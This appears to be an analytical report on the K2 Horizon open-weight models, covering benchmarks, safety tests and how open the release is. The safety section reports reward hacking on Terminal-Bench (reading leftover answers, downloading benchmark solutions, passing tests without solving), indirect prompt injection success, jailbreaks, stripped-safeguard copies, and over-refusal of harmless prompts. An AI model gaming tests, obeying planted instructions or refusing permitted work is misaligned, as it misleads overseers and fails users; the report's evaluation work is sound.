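| Score, % | K2 Horizon 375B | K2 Horizon 32B | K2 Horizon 36B-A4B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 34.0 | 24.1 | 26.8 | 48.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 79.8 |
| SciCode | 42.7 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 33.9 |
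| GPQA Diamond | 87.3 | 82.8 | 80.8 | 90.5 |
| CritPt | 8.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| AA-LCR | 76.0 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 23.0 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 74.7 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 69.7 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B beat IFM's flagship on six of nine measures with about a fourteenth of the parameters. Because it is dense, it does a similar amount of arithmetic per token, but it needs far less memory. With Qwen included, the flagship drops to third on both τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench, so it is first or second on 6 of the 12 agentic and coding tests, which is no longer "most". Adding Kimi K3, or Qwen's missing scores on the other tests, could lower that count further.

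In fairness, Qwen3.8 27B changed the rankings for almost every developer. On 17 August, Willison called it "a truly astonishing model" because it came within a point of GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's overall index. But that was two and a half weeks before K2 Horizon launched.

The K2 Team also claims that the flagship "approaches closed frontier models on agentic tasks". It compared the flagship with GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On the eight agentic tests, the flagship beat Luna on three, by 0.5 to 2.9 points. It beat Sonnet 5 on only one of the seven tests they share. It is fair to say that the flagship approaches these closed models, but calling them "frontier" is generous. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index in August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points, and Luna had 52. IFM also ran Terra at its "high" setting and Luna at "max", so Terra's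 scores may understate what it can do.

### The middle sizes

The finished 36B-A4B scored close to the dense 32B, as it had after mid-training. It was ahead on three of the nine measures in the table, level on one, and behind on the other five by at most four points.

The K2 Team says the 36B-A4B performs "on par with or even exceeds" dense models that use eight times as many parameters per token. The two open-weight dense models in that comparison are Muse Glimmer 30B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The 36B-A4B beat Gemma on five of nine measures and Muse Glimmer on four, so the claim is accurate for these two. It was much weaker than Muse Glimmer on long documents, scoring 66% to Muse Glimmer's 80%. The comparison leaves out Qwen3.8 27B, which beat the 36B-A4B on eight of the nine measures.

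Among sparse models, the 36B-A4B did best on τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench, beating even the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. It beat Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, the closest to it in size, on six of the nine measures, tied on one and lost on two.

The comparison with OpenAI is more misleading. The K2 Team notes that both mid-sized models exceed GPT-5.6 Luna on τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench. Here, though, Luna ran at its medium setting:

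| Score, % | 36B-A4B | 32B | Luna, medium | Luna, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 26.8 | 24.1 | 17.7 | 31.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 58.6 | 62.6 | 53.2 | 80.9 |

At full effort, Luna beats both models on both tests. IFM labels the settings clearly, but it doesn't explain why it ran its own models at high effort and Luna at medium. A year earlier, critics of K2 Think had similarly complained that rivals were tested at less than full strength.

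IFM launched the 32B as an unfinished checkpoint. Further training mainly made it better at declining questions. IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* gives the launch version a non-hallucination score of 58.3%, compared with 69.7% in November. The model's AA-LCR score rose from 65.3% to 68.0%, and its CritPt score from 1.4% to 2.9%.

### The small models

The 7B and 3.7B lead their size groups by margins that none of the larger models match. The 7B's rivals are Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and IBM's Granite 4.2 8B. The 3.7B's rivals are Qwen3.5 4B, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, Granite 4.2 3B and G9v3 3B. The table gives the highest score among each model's rivals on each test.

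| Score, % | 7B | Best rival | 3.7B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real programs) | 72.4 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 41.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 39.7 | 25.8 |
| τ³-Banking | 25.8 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 6.8 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software correctly) | 67.0 | 65.7 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| SciCode | 33.6 | 38.2 | 25.8 | 24.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | 72.7 | 73.2 | 64.5 | 69.7 |
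| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 15.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.6 | 80.6 | 68.9 | 77.1 |
| AA-LCR | 68.0 | 65.3 | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 90.2 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 85.7 |

Both models also lead on the February 2026 HMMT contest, the 7B with 77.8% and the 3.7B with 75.2%. The 7B led on 7 of 11 benchmarks and came second on the other 4, so the K2 Team's claim that it outperforms similar models on most benchmarks holds. IFM let these models write up to 500,000 tokens per AIME problem, so some of the maths scores come from very long answers that few people would wait for on a phone or laptop.

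The SWE-bench Verified scores are the most impressive and the hardest to judge. IFM ran the standard 500 tasks with a public agent program and cut off internet access while the model worked, so it could not look up the real fix. There is also weak evidence that the models had not memorized many of the solutions. The 7B and 3.7B both scored about 1.6 times as high on SWE-bench Verified as on Terminal-Bench, close to the ratios for the two Qwen3.5 models (1.7 and 1.6). Memorizing many solutions would probably have raised the K2 models' ratio. The evidence is weak because the ratio varies widely among the other rivals, from about 0.5 for Nemotron 3 Nano to 2.7 for G9v3 3B.

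However, IFM trained these models on millions of pull requests that may include some of the solutions, and cutting off the internet doesn't stop the models from using any solutions they learned in training. The 22- and 24-point leads are also larger than those on any other test in the table. Neither model came first on LiveCodeBench, which tests programming without an agent. IFM set no limit on the number of steps its models could take, but it doesn't give the settings used for the rivals' scores.

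The small K2 models are probably much better agents than others of their size, since they also lead by 11 to 18 points on Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking. IFM trained them heavily on agent sessions, which would explain their lead. The size of the SWE-bench lead is less certain. A simple check would be to test both models on bugs that developers fixed after September 2026.

The 0.9B is a more specialized model. It beat Qwen3.5 2B, which is twice its size, at competition maths and writing short programs. On AIME 2026, it scored 48.5% to the Qwen model's 38.8%. But on GPQA Diamond it scored 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while Qwen3.5 2B scored 54.9%. Qwen3.5 2B was also far better at calling other software, scoring 43.6% to the 0.9B's 28.0% on BFCL. The K2 Team acknowledges both weaknesses. For a phone assistant, the weakness in calling software is probably more serious than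 any gap in maths.

### Finding mistakes in mathematics papers

IFM also built its own test, MathErrataBench, and its flagship did poorly on it. A model reads each of 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, and lists the mathematical problems it finds. The test contains 717 known issues, most of them based on corrections that authors made in later versions of their own papers. In one example, a theorem states that an error shrinks with the fourth power of the step size, but expanding the formula shows that it shrinks only with the third. Halving the step therefore reduces the error to an eighth of its size, rather than the sixteenth that the theorem implies.

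IFM's approach avoids a problem with earlier benchmarks, which often planted errors in papers and so can contain mistakes that no mathematician would make. Of the 717 issues, 47 are serious, meaning that fixing them would require an essentially new proof or a major loss of content. Almost a third are overclaims, where a theorem or the surrounding text states more than the paper shows.

| Share found, % | All issues | Serious issues | Papers with every issue found |
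|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4 | 95.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8 | 80.9 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5 | 89.4 | 17.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8 | 68.1 | 17.0 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 35.7 | 55.3 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5 | 57.4 | 9.5 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6 | 53.2 | 6.0 |

K2 Horizon came eighth of the eleven models tested. It found 41% of the issues in formal results but only about a quarter of those in the prose or in algorithms, and it missed 21 of the 47 serious ones. An author could use it as an extra check, but a report of no issues would be weak evidence that there are none.

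The list of known issues is incomplete, so IFM does not penalize reports that match nothing on it. This favours models that report many issues. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the others reported between 2 and 7. Its roughly 3,000 reports identified 555 known issues. Nobody counted how many of the rest were real mistakes rather than false alarms, and a referee would have to read them all.

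The comparison has other limitations. Each model read each paper only once. Three of the closed models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, ran at medium effort, while the others ran at their maximum. The judge that matched reports to known issues was GPT-5.6 Luna, and IFM did not measure whether it favours the two other OpenAI models. The corrected papers are also public, so some models may have seen them in training. These limitations are unlikely to explain away a gap of 42 points, but they could change the order around K2 Horizon, which is only two points ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

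### From 47 to 18 on the same index

At launch, the flagship scored 47 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind GLM-5.2 at 53 and Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 each. IFM's own results on the tests in that index also average about 47, if the tests within each category count equally. This agreement is reassuring because IFM's headline scores for K2 Think had depended on outside models and extra attempts.

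The number then fell twice. A stored copy from late October of Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives 31, well above the median of 18 for large open-weight models. By November, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, gave 18.

The main reason is that the index became harder. Between September and November, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond and the long-document test AA-LCR, and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a newer edition. K2 Horizon had earned three of its four highest scores on those tests. The new tests include scientific research in a terminal and multi-week office projects with thousands of files. Some also contain images, which K2 Horizon can't read. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of language-model designs, warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect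 changes in the tests as well as in the models.

Comparisons within one version are safer. K2 Horizon scored about 90% as high as Qwen3.8 27B at launch and again in November, when the scores were 18 and 20. On version 4.3.2, the last before an overhaul in late October, K2 Horizon scored 31, three times the estimated 10 for K2-V2 but well below the 53 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. K2-V2*.

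What did change was the competition. These are some of the open-weight models on the November version:

| Model | Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | Total parameters (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 2,800 | 104 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 35 | 774 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | 552 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 753 | 40 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 1,100 | 52 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | 27 | 27 |
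| K2 Horizon 375B | 18 | 375 | 23 |
| Beam 1.0 | 18 | 501 | 23 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than seven times K2 Horizon's size, so its lead is not surprising. The comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is less favorable to K2 Horizon, because Flash scores almost twice as high while using fewer parameters per token. The K2 Team had stressed how much the flagship achieved with only 23 billion active parameters, but within about two months this efficiency was no longer unusual.

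By early December, Artificial Analysis was also ranking models on a Progress Index, which estimates general ability from many tests. Its *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)* lists twelve large open-weight models with scores from 314 to 337, led by Kimi K3.1 Pro. The list does not include K2 Horizon, though it does include Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, which has fewer total and active parameters than K2 Horizon.

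People who use the flagship through an API may care about its speed as much as its rank. In October, Artificial Analysis measured 119 tokens per second, compared with a median of 75 for similar models. But the first token took 17 seconds to arrive, compared with a median of about 2. That delay would be annoying in a conversation but matter much less in a long agent job. IFM was the only provider listed at the time, and it charged nothing.

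## How do the models behave when safety and honesty are tested?

The K2 Horizon flagship refuses almost all openly harmful requests as a chatbot, but it gave usable help on 42% of malicious tasks when the K2 Team tested it as an agent with tools. The team published both results in November, two months after the models became available to download. IFM's launch-day page for the 36B-A4B included no safety results.

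### The earlier models

Cheng and colleagues tested K2 Think on 23 public safety datasets, with 100 prompts from each. It scored 0.83 out of 1 for refusing harmful requests, 0.89 for staying safe over a whole conversation, and 0.72 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Its weakest area was cybersecurity and data protection, at 0.56, and it scored only 0.47 on requests for help with cyberattacks. Outside researchers also got past K2 Think's safeguards, according to SecurityWeek's *AI jailbreak*.

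K2-V2 did better than K2 Think in IFM's tests and responded as intended to 86% of 14,700 prompts. Its worst fault was excessive caution. It scored 0.11 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python program.

K2-V2's other scores may be too high. According to *K2-V2*, IFM built the safety training data partly from the Do-Not-Answer dataset and from published jailbreaks, and the tests used some of the same sources. IFM says it removed test questions from its fine-tuning data, but doesn't say whether these included questions from the safety tests.

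For K2 Think V2, MBZUAI reported safety rates of 97% to 98% in three areas and 83% in a fourth, which covers privacy and physical safety. It rated the risk in that fourth area "Critical" in its table but called the model's performance there satisfactory in the text above. MBZUAI also said it had resolved over-refusal, but the table has no score for it. K2-V2, the model's base, had done very badly on over-refusal less than two months earlier.

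### K2 Horizon as a chatbot

The K2 Team tested K2 Horizon on 88 English-language tasks with 16,458 prompts in total, using libra-eval, the software behind *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), a ranking that combines safety and capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. It identified any harmful content in an answer before considering the request, so that an opening disclaimer would not make a harmful answer look safe.

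| Score, from 0 to 1 | K2 Horizon 375B | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Answering harmless prompts | 0.800 | 0.637 |

The totals are equal, but the new model is more helpful and easier to manipulate. It is still too cautious at times, declining about half of the prompts in the two hardest sets of harmless questions. It scored 0.976 on direct requests for harmful content, higher than Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

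Size made little difference at the top of the range, where the 36B-A4B scored 0.895 overall and the 32B scored 0.885. Even the 0.9B scored 0.873 on direct harmful requests, but the smallest models did much worse at recognizing physical dangers, getting facts right and disagreeing with a mistaken user. Models of every size refused too many harmless requests and were vulnerable to persona-based jailbreaks, requests for help with cyberattacks, and messages that try to override the developer's instructions. The K2 Team concludes that these four weaknesses come from the training recipe, so one change to the recipe could improve all six models.

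Real attackers would probably succeed more often than the attacks in these tests. The team tried each prompt once, and most of the attacks were already public, whereas an attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until it works. The judge was also given only the final answer, so the tests would miss a secret that K2 Horizon revealed only in its written reasoning, as K2-V2 sometimes did with a password.

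The K2 Team added four tests about the UAE. The flagship refused 99.5% of harmful requests involving government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and infrastructure, compared with 96% for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek. The team thinks the other models lack the regional knowledge to recognize some of these prompts as harmful. This may be right, but the result also depends on what IFM, a laboratory of a state university, counts as harmful. If the prompts include legitimate criticism, refusing it also raises a model's score.

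A second UAE test used leading questions on controversial subjects, for which the best response is a balanced answer. The flagship declined 12% of the questions and gave fully neutral answers to 71%. K2-V2 declined 29.5% but scored higher overall because refusals count as balanced.

### K2 Horizon as an agent

The agent tests consisted of 254 malicious and 57 harmless tasks in which a model used a web browser, code, files or other tools. Every model used the same agent program, OpenCode, in a disposable sandbox without internet access.

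In 194 of the malicious tasks, the user asked openly for something harmful. Another 40 tested indirect prompt injection, where the user's request is harmless but a web page or file that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. The last 20 spread a harmful aim over several innocent-looking messages. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, read the full record of each attempt and rated the help from 0 (none) to 3 (substantial or complete). People graded the 20 multi-message tasks. The main measure is the share of attempts rated below 2, in which the agent gave no usable help:

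| Share of tasks, % | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable help: direct requests | 66.0 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
| No usable help: indirect injection | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| No usable help: several messages | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| No usable help: all malicious tasks | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

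The injection result is the most worrying, because the user has done nothing wrong. In 25 of the 40 tasks, the flagship gave usable help to whoever planted the instructions, and in 22 of those it did all or nearly all of what they asked. Kimi K3 did better by only one task, so this is a general problem with agents. The K2 Team warns against ranking models on the multi-message row.

GLM-5.2 was the safest model but completed fewer harmless tasks. Kimi K3 was safer and more useful than K2 Horizon, so helpfulness alone does not explain K2 Horizon's lower safety.

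The flagship did best when a request described the harm in words. It fully refused 84% of the direct requests in the general category, close to GLM-5.2's rate. On malicious tasks involving files, it refused 30%, while GLM-5.2 refused 85%. The K2 Team calls this "shallow safety", meaning that the model responds more to the vocabulary of an attack than to what an action would do or whether the user has the right to do it. The training data may be one cause. K2-V2's safety data consisted of questions and answers, and if IFM used similar data for K2 Horizon, its training included few examples of refusing an action.

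Larger models were not clearly safer. The 32B gave no usable help on 59.1% of malicious tasks, slightly better than the flagship, but it completed only 66.7% of the harmless ones, so it was probably unable to do some of the malicious tasks. The 0.9B gave no usable help on 90% of the harmful web tasks, the best rate the team reports for any size, perhaps because it could not operate the browser well enough. It helped every time it was asked to run malicious code. The 32B did best on those tasks, giving no usable help on 30.8% against the flagship's 23.1%, but these percentages imply a set of 13 tasks, so it led by a single task.

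The K2 Team concludes that the three largest models are suitable for chat if developers test them for the intended use and add their own safeguards. For agents, it recommends human approval of consequential actions and tight limits on access to files and code. It says the results do not support unattended use of a model of any size, which is a serious restriction because IFM trained the models largely to work as agents.

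### Dangers outside the tests

The K2 Team did not test whether the models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, nor did it test deception or persuasion. For cyberattacks, it measured how often the models refuse to help, not how useful their help would be.

NIST, the American standards agency, measured the second of these for Kimi K3. One test checked whether a model could turn software flaws into attacks that let an intruder run any code on the target machine. Kimi K3 succeeded in none of 41 attempts, while the most capable models averaged 20 successes. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K2 Horizon is weaker than Kimi K3 on general tests, so it is probably less dangerous here too, but IFM has not published a comparable measurement.

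### Shortcuts on Terminal-Bench

An agent can also pass a test by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The K2 Team checked for this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the flagship attempted each task eight times and passed 500 of 712 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compared the record of each pass with the reference solution and flagged 24 as cheating. Counting these as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

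In eight of the flagged attempts, the agent read an expected answer that the benchmark's makers had left in the task's files. In five, it used other reference material from those files. In another five, it copied the fix from the public project the task was based on, and in four it downloaded the benchmark's own solution. In the other two, it made the tests pass without solving the task. In one case, the agent accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, then found the task's public repository and downloaded what it needed. It called the discovery a "Jackpot!" The word appears in four of the 500 records, and the judge flagged all four.

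The judge model may miss shortcuts that the agent did not mention in its reasoning, and some of the behaviour it flags is debatable. For example, a programmer who finds that the maintainers have already fixed a bug would normally use their fix. If the judge missed as many cases as it found, the true rate would be about 63.5%. The K2 Team reports this audit only for its own model, so the corrected 66.9% is not comparable with rivals' uncorrected scores.

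### Knowing less and declining more

The flagship combined a non-hallucination score of 74.7% with an accuracy of only 23.0%, mainly by declining questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as

*i / (p + i + a)*

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined. The non-hallucination score is 100% minus this rate. Correct answers do not enter the formula, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

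*KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, shows the effect in two small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions, but Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7%. The study also warns that declining too often makes a model less useful, and GPT-OSS-20B declined 56% of its questions.

Jackson and colleagues also calculate an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. These figures follow from the published accuracy and non-hallucination scores:

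| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index | Right among right and wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 24 | 36 | 16 | 63 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24 | 20 | 56 | 4 | 55 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 23 | 19 | 58 | 4 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16 | 26 | 59 | −10 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43 | 53 | 4 | −10 | 45 |

IFM rewarded the flagship for declining to answer during reinforcement learning, and that caution helped its score on this index. But when the flagship does answer, it is right only slightly more than half the time. The questions are difficult and the models had no search tools, so the models should be more accurate in ordinary use.

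### Does full openness make the models safer?

MBZUAI argues that full openness lets people everywhere "inspect, reproduce, and adapt" the models. To study the agent problem, a researcher could run the malicious file tasks on successive intermediate checkpoints, find where the refusal rate changes, and examine the data the model had just trained on. Because the weakness appears at every size, outsiders could also test a remedy on one of the small K2 Horizon models without needing a large cluster.

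The main argument against open release is that users can remove the safeguards. Featherless AI's *Huihui K2 Think abliterated* describes a copy of K2 Think that someone modified to reduce its safety filtering. IFM's refusal scores do not measure how such copies behave. IFM also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, or see what they do with it. For an open model, measurements of dangerous abilities therefore matter more than refusal rates, but the K2 Horizon tests do not include them.

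Removing safeguards requires only the weights, so this objection applies equally to Kimi K3 and other open-weight models. Publishing the data and code as well probably adds much more to safety research than to the danger, though it does help attackers somewhat, because they can see from the safety data which attacks a model was trained to resist. IFM also chose not to train K2-V2 to hide its developer's instructions, and acknowledges that this makes the model less suitable for some agents.

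The K2-65B team argued in 2024 that its release added no new risk because better open models already existed. That argument also applies to the K2 Horizon flagship, but it is harder to make for the 7B and 3.7B models, which beat similar-sized rivals on several agent tests and run on a personal computer, where no provider can notice misuse.

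## How open is K2 Horizon in fact?

By November 2026, IFM had published pre-training data, logs, code and intermediate checkpoints for all six K2 Horizon models, far more than most developers release. The largest gap is the data for mid-training and post-training, which taught the models to work as agents. Instead, IFM published software for making similar data. Much of the other material was also missing at the launch in September, so MBZUAI's claim of the "largest fully open" release was premature.

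### What IFM had released in September and November

| Item | 3–4 September | November | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | All six models, but the 32B unfinished | All six finished, plus 23 compressed versions | – |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Promised for the three largest models | 380 | Many of those saved in training |
| Pre-training data | Linked but not accessible | 21.6 terabytes in five datasets | Other publishers' datasets and most non-English text |
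| Mid- and post-training data | Mid-training data linked but not accessible | Software for making similar data | The data themselves |
| Code | Training code promised for the largest models | 17 repositories | Several data pipelines |
| Logs | Promised | 58 training runs | Small-scale experiments |
| Licences | Apache 2.0 for models and code | Apache 2.0, with CC BY 4.0 for TxT360-v2 | – |

MBZUAI's launch announcement described everything as already released. *K2 Horizon* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that the model pages linked to one pre-training and one mid-training dataset, and that both links returned an access error when the site tried them the next day. Neither dataset was among the 17 that IFM had made public.

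IFM's own pages also conflicted. *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, its page for compressed versions of the 7B, described the checkpoints, data and training code as already public, while its page for the flagship promised them for later. IFM had also created a page for SFT-Reasoning, one of the five datasets it later listed, but Hugging Face could not find any readable data files there. Goodtech's *K2 Horizon* (2026), a French report from 4 September, said the post-training code was still due "soon".

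KIberblick described this as IFM announcing more than it had yet delivered, rather than as fraud. That seems fair, since IFM delivered most of the missing items within about two months. But the November list does not include the mid-training dataset that the model pages had linked to.

### The missing data

IFM's download does not include more than half of the pre-training tokens the K2 Team prepared, and most of the missing text belongs to other publishers. The team prepared about 21 trillion tokens, of which 9.4 trillion came from public English-language, code and mathematics datasets, mostly Nvidia's. Another 1.9 trillion were in other languages. *K2-Horizon* describes both groups, but IFM does not redistribute either.

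Anyone can get most of that text from the original publishers. The Arabic text is harder to replace because much of it comes from the corpus used to train the Jais models, which combines web pages and public collections with books and news. Outsiders can collect some of the same sources but can't easily reconstruct the corpus IFM used.

The mid- and post-training data are a more serious omission. IFM's own pipelines produced three quarters of the agent sessions. To recreate them, an outsider would have to run several very large teacher models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B. IFM also made about 5 million requests to Keenable, a commercial search service, and ran some agents on live websites. Model outputs are partly random and websites change, so the recreated data would be similar but not identical.

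Some of the software is also missing. The K2 Team says it released "every pipeline" that built the data, but its list of code omits the pipelines for synthetic tool-use tasks, Kaggle data-science competitions and a simulated research community in which ten agents competed to publish papers. The list does cover pull requests, office files, science tasks, long documents and the adviser that helped agents finish their work. The team also prepared 52,640 conversations from its internal coding-agent sessions, which outsiders can't regenerate.

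Because the mid-training data are missing, outsiders can't search them for solutions to SWE-bench Verified. But they could run IFM's published selection software on the projects in the benchmark and see how many of the 500 pull requests it keeps. This would take little computing but wouldn't show whether IFM removed the solutions in a later step.

### Two definitions of open

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the parameters, the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The OSI does not require developers to release the data, because they can't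 always do so legally.

K2 Horizon comes close to meeting this definition. KIberblick found the Apache 2.0 licence on the pages of all six models. The licence lets people modify the models without publishing their changes. The technical report lists the outside datasets and describes how IFM processed the text. The main doubt is about the code, because some pipelines are missing and a skilled person would have to rewrite that part of the process from its description.

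LLM360's definition is stricter, and K2 Horizon does not fully meet it, although the K2 Team says it does. The definition covers every saved checkpoint, the optimizer states, the exact sequence of pre-training data and the fine-tuning data. LLM360 still promises on its Hugging Face page to release "all model checkpoints, code, and data".

For K2 Horizon, IFM deleted most checkpoints and usually kept one every 5,000 steps. At that spacing, pre-training alone would leave 220 checkpoints of the 32B, but the release contains 69 from all of the model's training stages. The list of released materials doesn't mention optimizer states. It names datasets by source but doesn't include the final sequence of training text, which the K2-65B team had published. Without that sequence, researchers can't easily repeat on K2 Horizon the memorization experiment that LLM360 ran on Amber.

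K2 Horizon is a much larger release than K2-65B but is less complete in some respects. It probably meets most of the OSI's requirements but falls short of the standard IFM chose for itself.

### What can "reproducible" mean?

Nobody can repeat the flagship's training exactly. Even IFM's own restarts from a single checkpoint did not always have the same result.

A more realistic aim is to follow the recipe and get a model with similar scores. The cost depends enormously on the size of the model. These estimates assume that processors run at 40% of their top speed and cost $3 an hour to rent:

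| Model | H200 processor-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 23,000 | $70,000 |
| 3.7B | 380,000 | $1.1 million |
| 375B-A23B | 1.6 million | $5 million |
| All six | 6.4 million | $19 million |

The figures cover pre-training and mid-training but not post-training, failed attempts or the cost of regenerating missing data. Smaller models may also use the processors less efficiently. Still, a well-funded university group could afford to repeat the 0.9B model's pre-training, while repeating the flagship's would take the resources of a company or a national programme.

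Repeating only the 3.7B's mid-training would be cheaper, since that stage took about 30,000 processor-hours, or $90,000 at the same price. IFM started it from an average of the model's last pre-training checkpoints, so an outsider could start from nearly the same point. A group could change one kind of data and measure the effect on the model's skills as an agent, but this experiment would require the data that IFM did not publish.

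The logs are also incomplete, because they cover 58 runs of the six models but not the 99 small runs that IFM used to choose its data mix. Publishing the logs of those small runs would let others check that forecast without training anything new.

People can already reproduce some results without any training by running the finished models through IFM's evaluation software and comparing the scores. Even this takes care with the 36B-A4B, because a small difference in one of the router's calculations could send a token to a different expert. SGLang's *K2 Horizon*, a guide to running the models on servers, includes a setting that copies how IFM's training software divided and rounded that calculation.

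### Is it the largest?

The claim that K2 Horizon is the largest open release makes sense only among models whose developers publish the data and training history as well as the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, is far larger.

Several projects are at least as open but work with much smaller models. The Allen Institute for AI published the mid-training and post-training datasets for Olmo 3, as well as the pre-training data, code and checkpoints. This makes Olmo 3 more open than K2 Horizon on the item that IFM left out. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters.

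Swiss public institutions released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Its developers published checkpoints, code and the means to rebuild the training data. Marin, a project led from Stanford University, released a 32-billion-parameter model in October 2025. Marin also conducts its research in public, so outsiders can follow its experiments, including the failed ones, as they happen, whereas IFM published its account after its experiments were done.

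Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, is the main challenge to the word "largest". Nvidia's policy for the Nemotron 3 family is to release the weights, training software, recipes and all the data it has the right to redistribute. If "fully open" means publishing weights, recipes and whatever data the developer can share, Nemotron 3 Ultra has a good claim to be both larger and fully open.

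IFM's advantage over Nvidia is its public record of training, which includes 68 checkpoints of the flagship and the logs of eight runs. Nvidia has generally concentrated on releasing base and finished models. A defensible version of MBZUAI's claim is that K2 Horizon is probably the largest model with a public series of checkpoints, detailed logs and most of the developer's own pre-training data. BLOOM was less than half the flagship's size. But this narrower claim became true only after the launch, when IFM released the flagship's checkpoints and data.

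### Why give it away?

Xing argues that progress in AI depends on "the ability to examine, build upon, and improve the technology", which an API doesn't give customers. In the same announcement, Hector Liu makes the more practical argument that developers can "verify every claim we make along the way". Outsiders can now verify many of those claims, but not the reason for the small models' high SWE-bench scores.

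K2 Horizon's training data are good evidence for Xing's position. Public datasets from other developers supplied more than 40% of the tokens that IFM prepared for pre-training. For the later stages, the team converted 30 public collections of conversations and agent sessions. Eighteen came from Nvidia, and these provided 93% of the 16.6 million examples that passed IFM's checks. K2 Horizon would have been much harder for a new laboratory to build if other developers had kept their data private.

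The K2 Team also published mistakes that companies usually keep private. In one recorded session, an agent repeated the same useless action 819 times over 1,241 turns. It wrote new reasoning each time, so checks of individual turns found nothing wrong. The team caught such cases by testing whether the agent's environment ever changed. Other laboratories can now use that check without first training a model on similar faulty data.

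Openness also suits IFM strategically. A well-documented training run remains useful after the model is out of date, and IFM can offer researchers something they don't get from a stronger model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

One objection is cost. If every checkpoint is as large as its model's final weights, the 380 checkpoints take up about 64 terabytes, three times as much as the published data. The flagship's checkpoints account for four fifths of those 64 terabytes. Downloading all the checkpoints at one gigabit per second would take about six days. Storage is still cheap compared with training, so the checkpoints' size is a reason to publish fewer of them rather than none. Preparing data and code that strangers can use may cost more than storage, because it takes the time of people who would otherwise be building the next model.

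A second objection is that rivals benefit without paying. A company can build a product on K2 Horizon, improve it and keep the improvements private. This would be a serious problem for a company that depends on selling access to its models, but IFM belongs to a state-funded university. IFM has not released the agent sessions, which are probably the data rivals would value most, and the November list does not include a reason.

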